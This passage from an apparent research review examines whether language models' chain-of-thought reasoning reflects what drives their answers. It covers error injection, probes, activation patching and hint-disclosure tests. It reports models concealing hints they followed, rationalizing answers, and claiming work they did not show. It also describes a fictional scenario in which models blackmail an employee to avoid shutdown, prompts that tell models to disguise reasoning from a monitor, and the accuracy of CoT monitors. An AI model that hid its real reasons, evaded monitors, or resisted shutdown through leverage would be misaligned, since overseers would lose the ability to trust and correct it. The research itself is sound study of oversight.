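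Jia and Mu had the judge re-sort the 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate, using four versions of the instructions. The share counted as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of their sample but with the published labels on only 76%, mostly because the published labels classed too many continuations as self-corrections. The instructions that required clear evidence of a correction came closest to the annotators' judgement.

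Better instructions can make the labels more consistent, but they can't show what happened inside the model. Gemma would produce the same text whether it compared the false value with the question and rejected it without mentioning it, or the false value had no influence at all.

Jia and Mu say that making the model continue, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, stops it from working the answer out again from the question. But the question is still in the context, and their example of a correction cites it. A model that recovers from a false step by going back to the question might still have relied on the original step when that step was correct. This possibility weakens the conclusion that the chain is merely "decorative" on easy tasks.

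### Following the information inside the model

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured attention in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On average, the answer tokens attended more to the reasoning than to the question, and even more to the earlier part of the answer. The question may have received less attention partly because it was shorter and further from the answer.

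Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel. In the middle layers, Zhang and colleagues found heads that attend to the start of the reasoning when the model begins its answer and move forward through the reasoning as the answer continues. They often stop near words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished one solution and starts to check it or try another.

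One of these heads helped trace a mistake. A model asked to simplify an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$ left out the constant from the correct answer, $6r^2 - 4r - 24$. Its reasoning included "C is 0" without any justification. When the model wrote those words, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the zero $r^3$ term with the constant. Averaging attention over all heads hid this link because most of the weight went to nearby words.

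Attention shows where information could have come from, but not whether the model used it. To test whether it did, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, copying internal values between runs as Brauer and colleagues did with filler. They made pairs of questions, such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and "Does a hexagon have 5 or 6 sides?" They then copied the internal values at one reasoning token in the first question's run into the same place in the second question's run. On their scale, 0 means this had no effect and 1 means it made the second run favour the first run's answer as strongly as the first run had.

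In the paper's main example, patching a single reasoning token moved the result to about 0.5. That is a large effect, but it leaves the model only about halfway between the two answers, so "flip" is a strong word for it. The effect faded in the later layers, just when patching the tokens right before the answer began to change the result. This suggests that the information moves from the reasoning to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the heads that follow the chain are.

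The patched token came from the sentence containing the chain's conclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model takes its answer from that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the earlier steps produced the conclusion.

### When the edit itself changes the computation

Editing a chain may also change how the model uses it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using the smaller gpt-oss model and 256 fixed-format chains that each add two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. If they changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second addition, a model that relied on the written number should continue with 641.

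Across the steps tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum into the answer, it copied an altered sum only about half the time.

When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit, it usually pointed out the error and fixed it. Human readers put 73.3% of 60 continuations in this category. In 3.3%, the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, and in 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct sum. In one of the remaining 10%, an edit had changed the first step of 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, and the model added "- 325", which brought the total back to the correct 427. This is an odd way to add 175, so the model had probably already worked out the sum and written a step to reach it.

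In the explicit corrections, the model may have checked the step and found the mistake, or it may have already had the correct sum and detected that the chain was leading to a different one.

Kang and colleagues also controlled the attention weights during the second addition. Without this control, the model followed an altered number 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to use the weights from unedited sums, this rose to 73.3%. Weights from other edited sums gave 14.7%, so imposing weights from another sum does not by itself explain the increase. In an unedited sum, the model attends to the number it has just written, but it seems to respond to an error by attending elsewhere.

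Fixing the attention is also an intervention, and it may have stopped the model from going back to the original question. The effect was also weaker at most of the other steps tested. But if the effect holds more widely, editing the text makes a model look less dependent on its chain of thought than it normally is. Gemma's 3.9% on GSM8K would then underestimate how much the model uses its own correct steps.

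### Which steps matter most

Researchers who alter a sentence in a model's reasoning often produce one the model would never write. Jia and Mu acknowledge this about their own edits, which include confident declarations that a wrong option is correct. Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes all the text. Researchers remove a sentence, let the model continue many times from that point, and check how often the answer differs from the answer in runs that kept the sentence.

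*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) uses 100 such continuations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes it as identifying sentences that plan the next part of the solution or backtrack from an earlier one. These sentences may matter because they determine which calculations the model does next. A calculation can appear less important in this test even if the answer depends on it, because the model can redo it in the new continuation.

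Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask instead how far into the chain the steps continue to matter. They corrupt one step, cut off the rest and measure the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence is the margin $m$, the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. The loss of confidence is

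$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin drops from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If corrupting a step makes the model more confident in the correct answer, the loss is negative. Gemma-2-9B had an average loss of −52.5 on a set of logic problems, even though it got 99% of them right.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the greatest average loss the "reasoning horizon". They report that it comes 70–85% of the way through the chain and that later steps add little or even do harm. Their detailed results vary more than this.

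| Task | Steps in chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Logical deduction | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

This table doesn't support, as a general rule, Ye and colleagues' suggestion that developers could safely cut the final 15–30% of a chain. Only three of the nine values are between 70% and 85%, and in two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut.

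They also acknowledge that cutting the chain after the corrupted step makes it hard to interpret cases where confidence hardly drops. The step may have had little influence, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to settle the answer.

Jia and Mu found that *early* errors affected the answer most often. Errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and in 22.5% when they came three quarters of the way through. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' result because the tests differ. An early error has more steps in which to spread if the model continues writing, but in Ye and colleagues' test the model has to answer immediately, so the error can affect the answer only through the text already written.

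### Reading the answer before the model writes it

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, its internal activations might contain signs of that choice. Researchers look for these signs with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

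The probes' score measures how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would give 50%. Before the model had written any reasoning tokens, the probes scored over 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 95% in three. The score dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 100% by the end. The decision the probe read at the start matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time.

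The model could therefore still change course in up to one case in five. The probe may also be detecting whether a request fits an available tool, rather than a decision. One of the benchmarks mixes requests that fit a tool with requests that don't, so a probe that detected the fit would predict the model's behaviour well even if the model had not yet decided anything.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A similar difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

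The reasoning usually changed to support the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally responded that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changed responses. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which the push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They labelled 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions and the other five as dismissing an obvious obstacle.

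These chains justify a decision that came from somewhere else, but they don't prove that the model had decided before it began to reason. The researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning, so it could have affected every sentence as well as the final choice. Part of the effect may also have come through the chain. The same push towards tool calls reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on this benchmark when the model reasoned, compared with 29% when reasoning was switched off. If the chain only justified the decision, switching it off should have made less difference.

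*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies a similar probe to yes-or-no questions, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It randomly varies whether "yes" is option A or option B, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting a preference for a letter.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, describe a further problem with probing activations partway through a chain. A model often names several candidates in its chain before settling on one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, so a probe may detect the next word instead of a decision. To separate the two, the researchers looked at points where the model was about to name a candidate it would later reject. They trained one probe to read that candidate and another to read the final answer.

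| Model | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes could easily predict the next candidate answer but could predict the final answer barely, if at all. Near the end of Qwen3.5-4B's chains, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer correctly 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. High accuracy so close to the answer is weak evidence of when the model settled on it.

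But the pattern reversed when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its thinking switched on. The probe then read the final answer much better than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe all at once, so they can't say why. One possible reason is that the model could answer many of the MMLU questions without a chain, whereas in the other task the probe found no sign of the answer before the reasoning began.

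Other studies that Han and colleagues summarise also give mixed results. Boppana and colleagues (2026) could read final answers early in the chain on easy MMLU questions. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end. Both findings could be right if models settle easy questions early and work out hard ones as they write. That would match the effect of difficulty on injected errors.

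Researchers can also fail to control a signal that a probe detects. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted with 86% accuracy whether an injected error would reach the answer. Pushing Gemma's activations along a direction found by a probe changed the outcome no more than a random push did. A strong push along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the error had reached the answer.

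### What is known about larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights to patch activations or train probes. Jia and Mu tested no models with 70 billion or more parameters. Basu and Chakraborty used a simpler test that works on closed models. They removed one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows how often the answer changed for some of their 16 models.

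| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

They conclude that most leading models write reasoning that doesn't affect their answers, while o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models do use theirs, but neither claim is secure.

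The low figures could come from repetition. For a review that reads "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all pointed to a negative verdict, and any one of them was enough to reach it. If the reasoning contains even two complete, independent routes to the answer, removing any one step leaves the answer unchanged. Basu and Chakraborty object that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 such routes to explain a figure of 0.1%, which is absurd. But they assume that with $k$ independent routes, removing a step changes the answer in at most $1/k$ of cases, which makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes for that figure, not the minimum.

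The high figures for o4-mini look suspicious for a different reason. When the model was given only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict on the film review just 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Most of the mismatches were therefore probably missing or unusable replies, and the same fault could have inflated the 88.3%.

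It is also unclear which text the test altered. OpenAI does not show users o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty presumably removed sentences from the explanation in its visible reply. The model would have written that explanation after its hidden reasoning, which may already have contained the answer.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also no longer the newest models, and the study's six tasks (sentiment, news topics, common sense, school mathematics, school science and medical exam questions) are all fairly easy for such models. Results for smaller models suggest that a strong model's answers to these questions would mostly stay the same if its reasoning chain were changed. A more informative test would alter a leading model's raw reasoning on problems close to the limit of what it can solve. The argument from serial depth gives the most reason to expect that the model needs its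 written steps on those problems.

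## Whether the text names what influenced the answer

An answer that depends on the chain of thought may also depend on something the chain never mentions, such as a remark in the prompt about what a professor thinks the answer is. Researchers usually test for this by adding a cue like this to the prompt themselves, so they know what to look for in the chain.

### Asking a question with and without a cue

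The researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. They keep only the cases in which the answer moves from another option to the one the cue points to, and check whether the reasoning text mentions the cue:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cue, with the cue mentioned}}{\text{all answers that moved to the cue}}$$

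Suppose the question about the four-foot wire has the options 6, 8, 12 and 24. A model that answers 8 without the professor's remark and 24 with it counts as influenced by it. If the model justifies 24 by multiplying 4 by 6 and never mentions the professor, it has not disclosed the cue.

Here are some invented results for 100 questions of this kind.

| What the model does when it sees the cue | Questions |
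|---|---|
| Gives the cued answer, as it did without the cue | 10 |
| Keeps its own, different answer | 56 |
| Moves to the cued answer and mentions the cue | 12 |
| Moves to the cued answer without mentioning the cue | 18 |
| Moves to one of the other two options | 4 |

The disclosure rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. It excludes the first two rows, although the cue may have made the model more or less certain there without changing its answer. Some of the 30 answers might have changed without the cue, because a model doesn't always answer the same way twice. Four answers changed to the two options that nothing pointed to, an average of two per option, so perhaps two of the 30 also changed by chance. If those two were among the 18 that didn't disclose the cue, removing them raises the rate to 12 out of 28, or 43%.

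The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. For example, a model might write that a professor favours 24 but then give the multiplication as its only reason.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes as the foundational demonstration for modern language models. They used cues to bias models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the chains of thought didn't mention the cues. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that this counts against the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain, because the test compares cases where the cue differs but the chain stays approximately the same. But two chains can both omit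 the cue and still differ because of it, so the cue could still affect the answer through the chain.

### Anthropic's tests of reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code from a grading program, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Some hints were correct and others were wrong.

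On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the more troubling kinds, including the unauthorized access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

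The team suspected that models would mention hints more often if they relied more on their chains of thought, so they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The rate at which the model mentioned hints at first rose, in relative terms, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

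In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained the model in environments that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the environments it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. In one example, the model is asked whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish. It may write a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. In other cases, it reasoned to the correct answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one. A careful reader could notice that switch, but a consistent argument for fish would give no such warning.

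The models could often answer these multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought, as the team acknowledges, so the results may not carry over to tasks that require written reasoning.

### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models moved to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding a sixth type of hint that only reordered the options. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to the number of parameters a model uses per token. The larger gpt-oss model, which uses 5.1 billion, disclosed 84.9% of the hints, while QwQ-32B, which uses 32 billion, disclosed 56.3%.

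In Young's test, DeepSeek R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Anthropic had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his standard for disclosure was broader. Such a large difference for nominally the same model means that a disclosure rate depends on the test as well as the model.

Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three other language models then judged the cases without a match.

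| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer a grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge rated the reasoning as dependent on that opinion in only about half the cases. In the rest, the model probably noted the opinion and then gave other reasons for its answer. A reader of that reasoning would know the cue was there but would have to guess whether it affected the answer.

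In Young's results, some models rank very differently under the two methods, although he writes that the relative rankings are stable. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh under the Claude judge to first under the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from third to ninth.

Using wrong hints may also have raised the rates. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because, when a hint is right, the model can find a sound argument for the answer without referring to the hint.

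### What the reasoning mentions and the final answer omits

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) is a second analysis of these runs. It compares the reasoning text with the reply that a user sees by searching both for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
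| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So when the reasoning contained such words, the final answer left them out 63% of the time. The models differed greatly. For gpt-oss, 93% of the cases fell into the first row, compared with only 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of gpt-oss's 819 final answers mentioned the hint. When models followed the professor, their final answers mentioned it more than half the time. They were much less likely to mention following a supposed earlier answer or using unauthorized information.

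These figures are rough because the search words include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain them. Some of the cases are ones in which the model would have chosen the wrong option without the hint. A model that leaves the hint out of its final answer isn't necessarily hiding it, because the models were prompted to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to such a request doesn't need to give reasons. Still, someone who sees only the final answer will miss much of what the reasoning reveals.

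Other experiments suggest that asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasons into the reasoning text, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the insertions affected the output but the models didn't disclose them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a test in which a model could name primes around the 9,950th to 9,999th only because the prompt contained a "top-secret shortcut" with the answer. When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, the model didn't reveal the hint.

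### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

All these tests rely on artificial cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025, revised 2026), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for hidden influences without adding any. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which shouldn't both get the same answer. The pairs covered subjects such as the locations of places and the release dates of films.

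In one case, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When they reversed the question and asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered No in 126 of 200 runs, and argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable to someone who read only that one. Pres and colleagues similarly note that when models defer to a user's opinion, each response can look coherent, and the problem appears only when someone compares several.

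Models can also make random mistakes, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions has to differ by at least 50 percentage points. With ten responses to each, this means that at least 15 of the 20 give the same answer.
- Across all questions of that type, such as comparisons of book lengths, the model's answers have to lean towards Yes or No by at least five percentage points.
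- The question it gets wrong more often has to be the one whose correct answer goes against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret because ambiguous questions could account for them entirely. In earlier versions of the study, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous. R1's rate amounts to only 18 pairs, and the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking amounts to two. GPT-4o mini has about 650, too many for ambiguity to explain.

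Arcuschin and colleagues propose that the wording of a type of question biases the model towards Yes or No, and that the model then writes reasons to fit. They cite as evidence that probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. But the order of the names might instead affect which facts the model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film in the first question and a different one in the second, and its chain would accurately report what it had recalled. In the typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs switched arguments with no inconsistency in the facts, which faulty recall can't explain. In 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too selective to be accidental, but the changes fit both explanations.

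They also found chains in which the model claimed work it didn't show. One problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, is to find every $n$ for which the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for $n = 1$, tried a single example for $n = 2$, and then stated that "careful examination" ruled out every larger $n$. The final answer was correct. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

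A chain can also give a reason that made little difference to the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a fictional scenario in which models threaten to reveal an employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Some chains contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and had the models continue, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the employee. Removing sentences that planned the threat had more effect. The remarks about survival therefore probably explain little about why the models chose blackmail.

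### Cues that take work to use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results don't make the text useless. The paper examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A model can take in "the answer is A" within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. But if it has to work out what a clue means, some of that work should appear in the text.

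METR first pointed out that when the hint is correct, the usual method can mistake random changes of answer for use of the hint. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice without a hint, it got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the researchers had added correct hints before the second attempt, all 16 changes would have looked like undisclosed uses of them. The chance correction in the invented example would miss most of these changes, because it assumes that random changes are spread evenly over the options.

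METR therefore used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer then almost certainly came from the clue. The researchers prepared 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. The researchers tested whether a clue required written reasoning by checking if the model could solve it when it had to answer immediately.

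They used two standards for the text. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue in its chain. The relaxed one also accepted a chain that showed every major step in working out the clue. For example, if the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, later add 7, and answer 23. This fails the strict standard because the dream is made up, but it passes the relaxed one because the chain shows the calculation.

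Models didn't reliably disclose even the difficult clues under the strict standard, but they nearly always did under the relaxed one. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and in those the model may have solved the problem without the clue.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the question, chain and answer but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, so a chain that doesn't mention the clue can still reveal that the model used it. But these rates would produce many false alarms if models rarely used clues. If a model used a clue in 100 of 10,000 runs, o3 would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 376 others.

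The setting also made detection easier than it would be in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that strongly urged models to use them. The model couldn't solve the problems in the runs with clues but could sometimes solve those in the runs without, so the monitor may partly have noticed that the model was struggling before it suddenly had an answer. METR acknowledges both limitations. It also tried prompts that told models to disguise their reasoning. These reduced disclosure of easy clues but not of hard ones, and the monitor still caught the models because their reasoning looked so odd.

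Emmons and colleagues had found a similar difference between simple and complex hints in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot found it in 11 models from six families. Models followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but the rate for complex hints stayed near the baseline. These results are weaker support than METR's, because when a model hardly follows a hint, there is little influence to disclose.

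The evidence therefore supports treating the reasoning text as a record of work the model couldn't do without writing. It gives much less support for treating the text as a record of why the model did that work, since the relaxed standard accepts the invented dream. METR itself expects the text to miss simple influences, such as a job applicant's ethnicity or the wish to agree with a user. A tendency to answer Yes or No is probably another. Many of the influences people would most want to know about in a hiring decision or a diagnosis could be this simple.

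### Three explanations for an omission

When a model follows a cue that its chain doesn't mention, there are at least three possible explanations. The cue may have influenced the answer directly, without going through the chain. It may have made the model more likely to write a particular chain, without the text showing why. Or the model may have represented the cue internally as a reason for its answer but left it out of the text. The third explanation is compatible with either of the others because it concerns what the model could have reported, not how the cue influenced the answer.

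Swapping chains between prompts, as in the wire example, can distinguish the first two, and it works in either direction.

| Experiment | If the cue acts directly | If the cue steers the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Put a chain written without the cue into the prompt with the cue | The answer moves to the cue | The answer stays the same |
| Put a chain written with the cue into the prompt without it | The answer stays the same | The answer moves to the cue |

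Macar and colleagues ran the second of these experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They used 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's wrong opinion made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to agree with it. For each question, they picked a chain that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and added the first sentence of the chain, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

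The more of the chain Macar and colleagues included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. This suggests many small influences on the reasoning rather than a single false step. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model checks its work, also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with planted hints support the same conclusion.

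The end of each curve is less informative than the middle because the researchers chose chains that reached the hinted answer, and the last sentences of such a chain may just state it. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. If the rate rose as gradually for those, the shape of the curve would reflect how models reach wrong answers in general.

Similar effects appeared without an explicit hint when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés were identical except for the names, which suggested different genders or ethnicities. The name affected which considerations the model raised about a candidate, and some of these, such as being overqualified, made it more likely to reject them. A reader would find a reason for the decision in the text but couldn't tell that the name had made the model more likely to raise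 it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found evidence for the third explanation by training probes on the internal activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used only chains that didn't mention the hint. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the chain and 95% of the time near the end, but in the middle its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model seems to return to the hint as it prepares its answer.

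However, the probes also did well when the model hadn't followed the hint, so a model can represent a hint without using it. Other probes predicted, before the model had written any reasoning, whether its answer would change to the hinted one. They scored 65% to 82%, where guessing would score 50%. These probes may have been detecting how uncertain the model's answer was, since a hint can probably change an uncertain answer more easily. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features affect the answer.

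The experiment with prime numbers has a similar weakness. Tools that read the model's activations could reveal the shortcut when the model did not, but they read the activations at the user's message, which contained the shortcut, so they may have detected only that it was available. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a probe aimed more directly at influence. It reads the activations where the model writes its answer letter, and its training labels come from comparing the probabilities of the answers with and without the hint. Such a probe could identify influenced answers from a single run, but by itself it can't show whether the influence came through the chain of thought.

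To show that a model had represented a cue as a reason but left it out of its reasoning text, researchers would have to suppress that representation and see whether the answer changed back to the one it gave without the cue. They could also ask the model to report everything that influenced its answer. If it followed cues as often as before but now mentioned them, it probably had the information all along. But the request might prompt it to list every cue it could find, so researchers would need to check how often it reported being influenced by cues that hadn't changed its answer.

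## How well models answer without reasoning tokens

A model doesn't need written steps for a question it can answer immediately. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 64% right without reasoning tokens, so reasoning could have added at most 36 percentage points to its score. GPT-6 Astra got 89% right without them, leaving at most 11 points to add. Treating reasoning tokens as extra context can explain only the part of a model's performance that exceeds its score without them.

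Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need to think out loud applies only to tasks too hard for a model to do without reasoning tokens. On easier tasks, written reasoning is optional, although a model that writes it may still rely on it.

### Measuring the ability in human time

The no-CoT time horizon measures this ability by how long a person takes on tasks that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, estimated it for models released since 2019. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used the same tasks to estimate it for Astra. Of the 37 benchmarks, 31 require a single token, so the model has only one forward pass after reading the question. The other six require longer output, such as a program, so the model can build on what it has already written in the answer.

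The researchers fit a curve to the results, which amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the success rate, adjusted for guessing, on tasks that take a person time $t$. The horizon is $h$, since $p(h) = 1/2$, and $s$ sets how steeply success declines. In the main fit for Astra, $h$ is 18.7 minutes and $s$ is 0.554. The curve then gives 80% for tasks of 1.5 minutes and 22% for tasks of 187 minutes. Such a shallow decline means that human time predicts the model's success only loosely. A person may spend ten minutes looking up a fact that the model recalls, or doing sums one after another that a network can do in parallel.

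GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. The researchers think Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their median forecast in *Think Fast* was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even at 8 minutes, Astra would pass the 7-minute mark more than a year early.

The size of the jump is uncertain, because the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes and contains the whole range for Astra. The scores on individual tasks are better evidence that Astra improved.

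| Task, answered without reasoning tokens | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
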